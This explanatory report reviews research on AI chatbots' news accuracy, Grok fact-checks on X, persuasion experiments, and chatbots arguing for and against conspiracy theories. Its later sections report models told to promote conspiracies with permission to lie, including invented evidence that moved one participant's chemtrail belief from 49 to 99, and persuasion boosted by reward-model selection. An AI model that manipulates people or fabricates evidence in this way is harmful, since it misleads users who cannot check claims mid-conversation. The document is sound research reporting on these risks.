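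The 20% figure is closer to an error rate than the 45% that news reports often cite as how often AI gets the news wrong. But it is a share of answers, most of which probably contained many correct statements. The journalists who judged the answers were well qualified, but they worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for an audience. The study also tested models from 2025, and much better ones have come out since. Results had already improved since a smaller BBC study published that February. The EBU wanted to repeat the test regularly, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

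Other tests start from a falsehood and record whether the chatbot repeats it. In January 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). That August, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods, and did better than both the search engines and the AI summaries above search results (Huo, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026).

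The two tests used different questions and chatbots, so they are poor evidence of a trend. They also do not show how often people receive falsehoods from chatbots, just as a count of Russian posts does not show what was in an average feed. A chatbot that repeats 28% of propaganda claims will rarely mislead a user who asks about recipes and tax forms. To estimate exposure, researchers would need to know how often people ask questions that contain false claims, and chatbot companies hold most of those records.

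Chatbot answers can also be true but misleading. In *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, Jordaan (2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but handled context and judgement badly, which lent some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. A test that only marks statements true or false would miss this, just as a count of flagged posts missed the *Chicago Tribune* story.

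### Who sees the mistake

Feeds and AI answers also differ in who receives their false information. A small group sees most of the false news in feeds, and many of them look for it. Errors in AI answers depend on the question, and reach people who only wanted to know when a match starts or what to do about a child's bumped head. These people aren't attached to the false claim, so they may be more willing to accept a correction, but they have no reason to suspect an error.

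Other people can object to a false public post, fact-checkers can find it, and the platform can add a warning for later readers. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader. Even if thousands of people get the same mistake from an AI Overview, none of them sees another reader's objection. Grossman and colleagues also found that overviews were less consistent than ordinary search results when the researchers repeated a search or changed its wording slightly, so the company may be unable to reproduce an error that someone reports.

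This privacy also limits the harm, because a false answer goes no further unless its reader passes it on, while a false post can spread from one user to thousands. The main difficulty is measurement. Researchers can estimate the total amount of error by sending their own questions, but they can't easily find out who received the errors or whether anyone corrected them.

### Asking Grok about a post

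X combines an engagement-ranked feed with a generative AI, Grok. Since March 2025, users have been able to tag Grok in a reply to ask whether a post is true, and Grok answers publicly underneath. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted more than 1.5 million English-language requests for fact checks to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were more often Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. Members of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans.

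Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts. According to figures in *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Many posts mix truth with exaggeration, so experts can reasonably rate them differently, and a disagreement with a fact-checker doesn't necessarily mean Grok was wrong. Grok may do worse during breaking news, when there is little reliable reporting to draw on. DFRLab found that it struggled with posts about the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025.

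The posts that people question are often true. Wack and Warren studied a sample of 47,899 requests to fact-check posts, made in January and February 2026. Among the posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. Some of the requests were jokes or taunts, but excluding them barely changed the result. Perplexity's model gave the same verdict for 84% of a sample of posts that Grok rated true and 80% of a sample it rated false, so the even split is probably not just a quirk of Grok. Simon and Altay consider doubt about true posts the bigger problem, but studies of exposure to falsehoods do not measure it.

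Community Notes, X's older system for checking posts, rarely helps users who ask Grok about a post. Only 3.3% of the posts they asked about had a note on display. Volunteers write the notes, and X displays a note once raters with differing views find it helpful. X displays only notes that call a post misleading, so readers did not see the 2,981 notes that volunteers had written confirming posts users asked about.

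Grok is also much faster. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found a median response time of 2.68 minutes in a sample of 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X. Among posts that people had asked Grok about and that eventually got a helpful note, the median wait for the note was 21 hours. Grok's replies are public, but half received 44 views or fewer, so most people who see a false post never see Grok's reply, whether it is right or wrong. Readers also have little to check, since only 30.4% of the answers that Wack and Warren studied named or linked to a source.

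People who do see such fact checks tend to learn from them. In an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, fact checks by Grok and Perplexity improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact checks had in other studies. When participants knew which AI had produced the fact checks, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's.

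An AI system can reach more people by writing Community Notes, which appear under the post for everyone. X now allows this, and *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested a system that wrote 1,614 notes over three months. Raters across the political spectrum rated these notes higher than notes people had written on the same posts, and more often described them as neutral and well sourced. The ratings measured helpfulness, not accuracy. A mistaken note would also reach everyone who saw the post, unless raters rejected it before X displayed it.

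## How far a conversation with an AI moves opinions, and why

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers tell a chatbot to argue for a position, such as building more nuclear power stations. Participants rate their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, exchange written messages with the chatbot for several minutes, and then rate it again. A control group discusses a neutral topic or has no conversation. If agreement afterwards averages 58 in the first group and 48 in the control group, the effect is 10 points.

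Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, led three of the main studies. The first, from 2025, compared ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. The other two, from 2026, tested chatbots against skilled human persuaders and measured whether people acted on what they had heard.

### The size of the effect

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average version of the chatbot moved people by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. People who disagree have more room to move, since someone who starts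 at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5.

Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 6.1 points. A conversation with the same model moved them about 3 points more.

Elections are a harder test of persuasion because many voters have already made up their minds. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned voters to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The table shows how much more often people said they would vote for a candidate after talking with that candidate's chatbot than after talking with the opponent's.

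| Election | Candidate | Difference in stated votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures combine the effects of two chatbots, because the comparison group heard the case for the other side. The pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris's share of stated votes by 2.1 points from before the conversation to after it, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's by 1.4. The American effects may be smaller because voters already knew a lot about the candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about.

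The American chatbots also made people who already supported their candidate about 2 points more likely to say they would vote. But all these answers are stated intentions, and participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out.

Lin and colleagues found that chatbots had larger effects than political advertising had in earlier studies. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared the two in one experiment. Some participants watched a 30-to-60-second campaign-style video arguing that immigrants who are in the US illegally should be allowed to pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The video raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3.

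These figures count people who became supporters, so they are not comparable with movements on a 100-point scale. People also spent much more time with the chatbots than with the video. A typical conversation lasted seven turns, and the chatbot wrote 614 words. The result shows that a conversation persuades more than an advert among people who agree to have the conversation, but a campaign can show an advert to people who would never start a conversation.

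In both experiments, Chen and colleagues found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least, with OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models in between. On the minimum wage, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share of supporters by 16.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7. The gap between Claude and Grok is too large to be chance, but the gaps between models next to each other in the ranking could be.

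### Contests with skilled people

Whether a chatbot persuades better than a person depends on how persuasive that person is, so for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited several kinds of human persuader, including four world champions of competitive debating. They ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. They randomly matched participants with a human or an AI without telling them which. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

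| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose the issues and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
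| AI | 6 models | Told to argue with information | about 12.9 |

The best persuaders in every group except the random members of the public won prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let debaters talk with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but they moved opinions by only 1.0 point more, which could be due to chance. None of the 318 individual persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect higher than the AI's average. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with a human.

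The contest favored the AI in some ways. All the conversations were in writing, between strangers, and human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A canvasser who persuades people well in person may type slowly. A friend or a family doctor might do better than any of these strangers, because people already trust them.

An earlier paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the models and people. It combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

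One reason for the conflict is that older models wrote much of the material. The search ended in May 2025, and the comparisons start with GPT-3, which came out before ChatGPT. The format probably matters more. In seven of the 12 comparisons, people read a single message, usually under 200 words. A model limited to one short message cannot answer objections, and it has no more room for arguments than a human writer does.

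Hölbling and colleagues found that models did better in conversations than in single messages once they controlled for the model and the topic, but 12 comparisons are too few to separate these influences reliably. The individual results also varied so much that we can infer little from the pooled estimate about any particular use. The contests are much better evidence about conversations with recent chatbots, though the pooled estimate may still be a fair guide to short leaflets and posts.

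### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 study, 36 to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Roughly a third of the effect in the election experiments lasted more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

The longest follow-up comes from the contests with skilled people. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants the same questions again, at least ten months after the conversation for half of them. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

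It is slightly surprising that a 14-minute conversation still had any effect after so long. The researchers argue that participants were therefore unlikely to have merely given the answers they thought were wanted. But the effect did decay, so a conversation in the last week before an election would be far more useful to a campaign than one in the spring.

A campaign could also talk to the same people repeatedly, but nobody knows whether the effects would add up. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) gives some reason for doubt. In that experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at steering people toward particular quiz answers than humans who had a financial incentive, but its persuasiveness declined as the quiz went on, while the humans' did not. A quiz is a special case, since people may notice that some of the advice is bad, but Velez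 and colleagues also found little effect when an assistant slipped in political arguments over eight weeks.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The 2025 study varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the user. The table gives the main results in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Effect without the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training | 10.6 | 1.6 (predicted) |
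| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The second and third rows describe a form of post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change the reader's opinion. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The study's headline figure is an increase in persuasiveness of up to 51% from post-training.

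The researchers conclude that people without large computers could build highly persuasive chatbots this way. That may be right, but their reward model was a version of GPT-4o, and training it took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, whose opinions were measured before and after. A small group would have more trouble getting this data than getting the small model.

Post-training can also make a large difference, even when it isn't aimed at persuasion. In a direct comparison, OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. The researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add slightly less than that.

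Personalising the arguments added the least. Political consultants have long promoted "microtargeting", or tailoring campaign messages to each person's characteristics. This works only if different people respond differently to the same message, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* explains that this is in dispute. In the 2025 study, researchers tried telling the chatbot each person's initial opinion and reasons, and training models on data that also included age, gender and party. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

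These results count against the idea that AI persuades mainly by exploiting what it knows about a person. Giving a chatbot a personal profile of the user made it only slightly more persuasive. But even a chatbot without a profile reads the user's objections and answers them, so the results do not show that responding to the person is useless.

### The quantity of information

Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better than seven other strategies, some of them popular with psychologists and campaigners. Two of the seven, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. In deep canvassing, the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging.

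Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the amount of information explained this, so they counted the checkable claims in each conversation. "Waiting lists fell by 12% last year" would count, but "patients deserve better" would not. Strategies that produced more checkable claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim. Across all the versions they tested, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness.

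In the contests with skilled people, the AI wrote 294 words per message and began replying in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. For a more direct test, the researchers made the AI in one condition write about 55 words per message and wait 92 seconds before sending each one. Its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared (difference 0.0, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

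Participants' ratings changed in a similar way. They rated the slower AI about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood were only 6 or 7 points lower, and they found the slower AI more human.

This is good evidence that AI's advantage comes from writing a lot quickly, but weaker evidence that it comes from the claims themselves. The limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together, and they also gave readers more time to think of counterarguments. If each claim were worth 0.30 points, as in the 2025 study, the AI should have lost 7.5 points by making 25 fewer claims, but it lost only 4.2. The two studies used different models, but it is plausible that later claims add less than earlier ones. Coaching may have helped the debaters so little because it gave them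 only 1.6 extra claims per conversation, worth about half a point at the 2025 rate.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations of why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each item. Their data fit all three. The second would explain why personal profiles add so little, since a chatbot that can make 37 claims depends less on choosing the right one in advance.

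A rival explanation is that AI sounds more confident, as *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* suggested after analysing the language in its quiz experiment. In the later contests, the AI hedged less than the human persuaders but also used fewer emphatic words, and adjusting for these habits did not reduce its advantage.

Chen and colleagues report the results that are hardest to reconcile with the information account. They reused the 2025 study's instruction to use facts and evidence, and found that it did not make chatbots more persuasive on average. It raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, but nearly halved that of GPT-5, from 20.4 to 11.0. When a language model rated the conversations, those with more explicit sources and numbers did not change opinions more. Opinions changed most in conversations where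 the chatbot urged people to do something, such as calling a representative.

As Chen and colleagues say, these ratings only correlate with opinion change. A chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the person has already changed their mind. Chen and colleagues also rated how prominent the evidence was rather than counting claims, and a chatbot can make many claims without naming a source. The results for GPT-5 are harder to dismiss, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random.

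Lin and colleagues told some chatbots not to use facts. In Canada, this cut the rise in stated votes for Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5, but it had no detectable effect on stated votes for Carney or for either Polish candidate. Chen and colleagues add that banning facts may simply make a model worse at conversation. The experiments support the view that chatbots usually persuade by giving information, with exceptions that depend on the model and the subject.

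### From opinions to actions

Changing an answer in a survey takes no effort, so it may not lead to any action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026) asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. The two experiments included 14,779 people in the UK, and the control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic.

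A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the chatbots that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. In the second experiment, arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised signing most, by 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan when and how they would act, at 21.2.

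The two effects may be uncorrelated because they occur in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already had. Someone who supports nuclear disarmament, for example, doesn't need persuading but may never have signed a petition. However, the lack of correlation is less certain than it looks, because the second experiment compared only eight strategies, which produced similar numbers of signatures.

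In the last contest with skilled people, 18 professional fundraisers competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to win donations to Save the Children. Their company had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each participant decided how much of a £1 bonus to give. On average, people gave 21.3 pence more than the control group after talking with the AI, and 6.6 pence more after talking with a fundraiser.

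The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, which differs from arguing about an issue. Most of the difference came from larger gifts, although the AI also got more people to give. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. The experiment offers no evidence that a chatbot would find more monthly donors, on whom charities depend heavily.

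Signing a petition and giving away part of an unexpected pound are real actions, but they take little effort or money. Researchers would need a different experiment to learn whether a chatbot can get someone to vote for a different party or set up a large regular donation.

### Why more persuasive chatbots were less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the 2025 study. The model's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate overall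 than the less persuasive August 2024 version.

The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average version made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A person talking with the most persuasive version would therefore hear roughly seven inaccurate claims and 16 accurate ones, compared with one and five from the average version.

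Conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model pushed to produce many claims may run out of solid ones and add doubtful ones. This explanation fits the results at least as well as the idea that the chatbots persuaded people by lying to them.

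The researchers also told one model to make things up, and it did not become more persuasive. This is a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

The contests with skilled people support the same conclusion, but in them accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Participants also seemed unable to tell the two apart, since the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought the other side had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Falsehoods therefore appear to work about as well as facts, and an unscrupulous persuader would have little reason to avoid them except the risk of exposure.

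In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. The political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in Nature Asia, describe this as "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

Still, a chatbot can become more accurate without becoming less persuasive. In the 2025 study, training open models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasiveness unchanged. In the later contests, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Developers therefore have some control over how accurate a persuasive chatbot is, and experiments on conspiracy theories have tested what happens when they use that control.

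## Whether AI persuasion favours the truth

In the contests with human persuaders, false claims worked about as well as true ones, and pushing a chatbot to be more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. The informing view could still be right if the truth gives a chatbot better material, making it more persuasive when it argues for a true conclusion than for a false one. Researchers have mostly tested this with conspiracy theories, because many people believe them and most are false.

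### Talking believers out of a theory

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. An AI condensed each description into one statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only those who rated it at 50 or higher stayed in the study. GPT-4 Turbo then received each participant's reasons and rating, with instructions to argue against the theory. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. After three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average, participants rated the statement again. A control group talked with the AI about an unrelated topic.

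In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more. Both are drops of about 20% from people's starting levels. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the treated group ended below 50, so most people became less sure of their theory without rejecting it. The effect was only 5.8 points among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

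The researchers questioned participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no significant rebound. In the experiments on persuasion, by contrast, less than half of the effect on political opinions remained after a month. Perhaps someone who has learned why the flag on the Moon seemed to wave still knows the answer the next time they see the film, whereas people keep hearing new arguments about the minimum wage. Nobody has tested this explanation.

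A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Many of the theories were old and well documented, so this was probably an easier test than the health questions on which AI search answers often went beyond their sources.

### The correction and the replications

In mid-2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, attached an expression of concern to it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the analysis code had not screened participants in the way the paper described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported both problems to the journal themselves.

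*Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, posted that September, contains the corrected data. It includes 2,094 believers, down from 2,190, of whom 2,044 had complete ratings. The summary still gives a drop in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The figures of 16.8 and 12.3 points come from the original analysis, so the corrected ones may differ a little.

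Replications are better evidence than a reanalysis, especially when the people running them have no stake in the result. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The original team ran most of the other replications.

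*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) is the most informative of these because it removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. The table shows the results of its first experiment, which had 1,290 participants.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
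| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Rated statement left out the person's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Belief rated before people set out their evidence | 10.3 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly differed from the standard one. In that version, the AI told more stories and appealed more to empathy, but still said the theory was false. If conspiracy beliefs mainly met psychological needs, this approach should have worked at least as well as facts. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so the framing of the conversation may have a smaller effect.

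The short replies reduced belief at least as much as the standard version, although they contained about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26. The earlier evidence suggested that AI persuades by making many claims. At the 0.30 points per claim found for political opinions, the short replies should have reduced belief by about 2.5 points less than the standard version. They may have worked as well because a person who relies on one particular piece of evidence may need only one good answer to it.

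In the second experiment, with 903 people, the standard conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a conversation on an unrelated topic lowered it by 1.4. A single message that addressed the person's own reasons lowered it by 11.8. Back-and-forth discussion may help a little, but a single message can produce most of the effect.

The effect also does not depend on people deferring to a machine. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even those one standard deviation below average in trust moved by 10.7 points in an analysis that pooled this experiment with the two from 2024. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the conversations also work when people think they are talking to a human.

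### When there are few facts to cite

Journalists and historians have had decades to build a record that answers conspiracy theories about the Moon landings. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments done without such a record, within days of two shootings: the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

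In both cases, conversations with the AI lowered belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did, roughly half the usual effect. They also lowered it by about 6 points more than a list of the known facts, which was accurate but did not address what each person found suspicious. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a similar pattern across many studies, in which rebutting specific details worked better than encouraging general scepticism.

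After the Trump shooting, the AI relied less on evidence than it does with older theories and more on advising people not to draw conclusions while so little was known. People can therefore respond to a good reason for doubt even when nobody has enough facts to settle the matter.

It is unclear whether these conversations make people more cautious about the next event. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, participants who had talked with the AI about the first attempt had about half the odds of thinking the truth would stay hidden from most people. But a similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

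### Arguing for the conspiracy instead

In all these experiments the AI argued against conspiracy theories, so they can't show whether it would have been equally persuasive arguing for them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues tested both directions in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. Initial belief averaged about 55 in the first experiment, so people had room to move either way. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

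The table shows the average change in belief. In every experiment except the third, the chatbots had permission to lie.

| Experiment | Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
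| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

The first two experiments found no significant difference between the two directions. One participant's rating of the claim that the government controls behaviour with chemtrails (aircraft trails that some people believe contain chemicals) rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence for it.

These results qualify the claim that people are moved by good evidence. The experiments with believers show that people change their minds when they get relevant facts. But they can't easily check whether a claim is true in the middle of a conversation, and an invented study can look as relevant as a real one. Lying didn't seem to give the chatbots an extra advantage, though. In the fourth experiment, 89% of Gemini's claims supporting the theories were false, compared with 41% of Claude's, and Gemini raised belief less.

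Participants had picked theories they were unsure about, and people who firmly reject a theory may be much harder to convince. Nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them straight after the experiment.

Participants did not penalise the chatbots that misled them. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people whose chatbot had argued for the theory, and by 0.37 among the others. Participants also rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and its information as newer to them. However, the paper is inconsistent, because an analysis of all four experiments together reports slightly better ratings for the chatbots that argued against the theories. The safer conclusion is that people trusted the two about equally, which suggests that trust does little to protect them from being misled.

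### Signs of an advantage for the truth

Although the averages were similar, large changes in belief were more common when the chatbot argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people whose chatbot argued against the theory moved at least 40 points toward the chatbot's position, compared with 7% of those whose chatbot argued for it. A strong rebuttal may be able to settle a question in a way that suggestive evidence cannot. Part of the gap could also come from the scale, because people who started above 50 had more room to fall than to rise.

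Corrections worked well too. After the chatbot argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The participant who had gone from 49 to 99 on chemtrails ended at 10. People who accept bad evidence can therefore still be persuaded by good evidence. But the correction came immediately, from someone who knew exactly which claims were false. A person misled by a chatbot at home would probably never get one.

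The largest advantage for the truth was in what people said they would share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. When Claude and Grok argued for the theories, they each raised willingness to post in favour by only about 9 points, and those increases could be due to chance. People may be more careful when their reputation is at stake. Participants did not actually publish the posts, because it would have been unethical to have them spread conspiracy theories.

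### What an instruction to be accurate does

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for the theories, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its effect when arguing against them hardly changed.

Some of this drop occurred because the model did not argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Often, the model had begun to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it still had about 64% of the effect it had without the instruction.

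A chatbot can mislead with true statements by choosing which ones to mention. It could tell someone worried about chemtrails that the US Navy once sprayed bacteria over San Francisco as a test, which is true, without mentioning that this has little to do with the trails behind airliners. Even the most accurate quarter of the conversations arguing for the conspiracy theories raised belief, by 5 points in the third experiment and by about 11 in the first two. Checking each sentence would not catch this, just as fact-checkers had no false claim to flag in the accurate but misleading news stories about vaccines.

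GPT-5.2, the remaining model in the fourth experiment, was allowed to lie but behaved much as if it had received the accuracy instruction. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined in another 15.6%, and belief in it fell by 14 points. Claude, Gemini and Grok complied at least 88% of the time. Companies can therefore build a chatbot that favours the truth by default, but in this test only one of the four had done so.

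These experiments tested chatbots told to persuade, but people more often use chatbots to find something out. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports trials with 2,858 people in which researching political topics with a chatbot raised their knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. This supports a modest version of the informing view, in which a chatbot not told to mislead is about as useful as a search engine.

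### Correcting a fact and changing a value

A chatbot that persuades someone that fraud did not decide the 2020 US presidential election makes that person's beliefs more accurate, because the question is factual. But whether voters should have to show identification is partly a question of values. Two people could agree on how often fraud occurs and how many eligible voters lack identification, and still disagree because one cares more about preventing fraud and the other about not turning voters away. Most political persuasion experiments measure views on policies and candidates, so a large effect does not mean that people became better informed.

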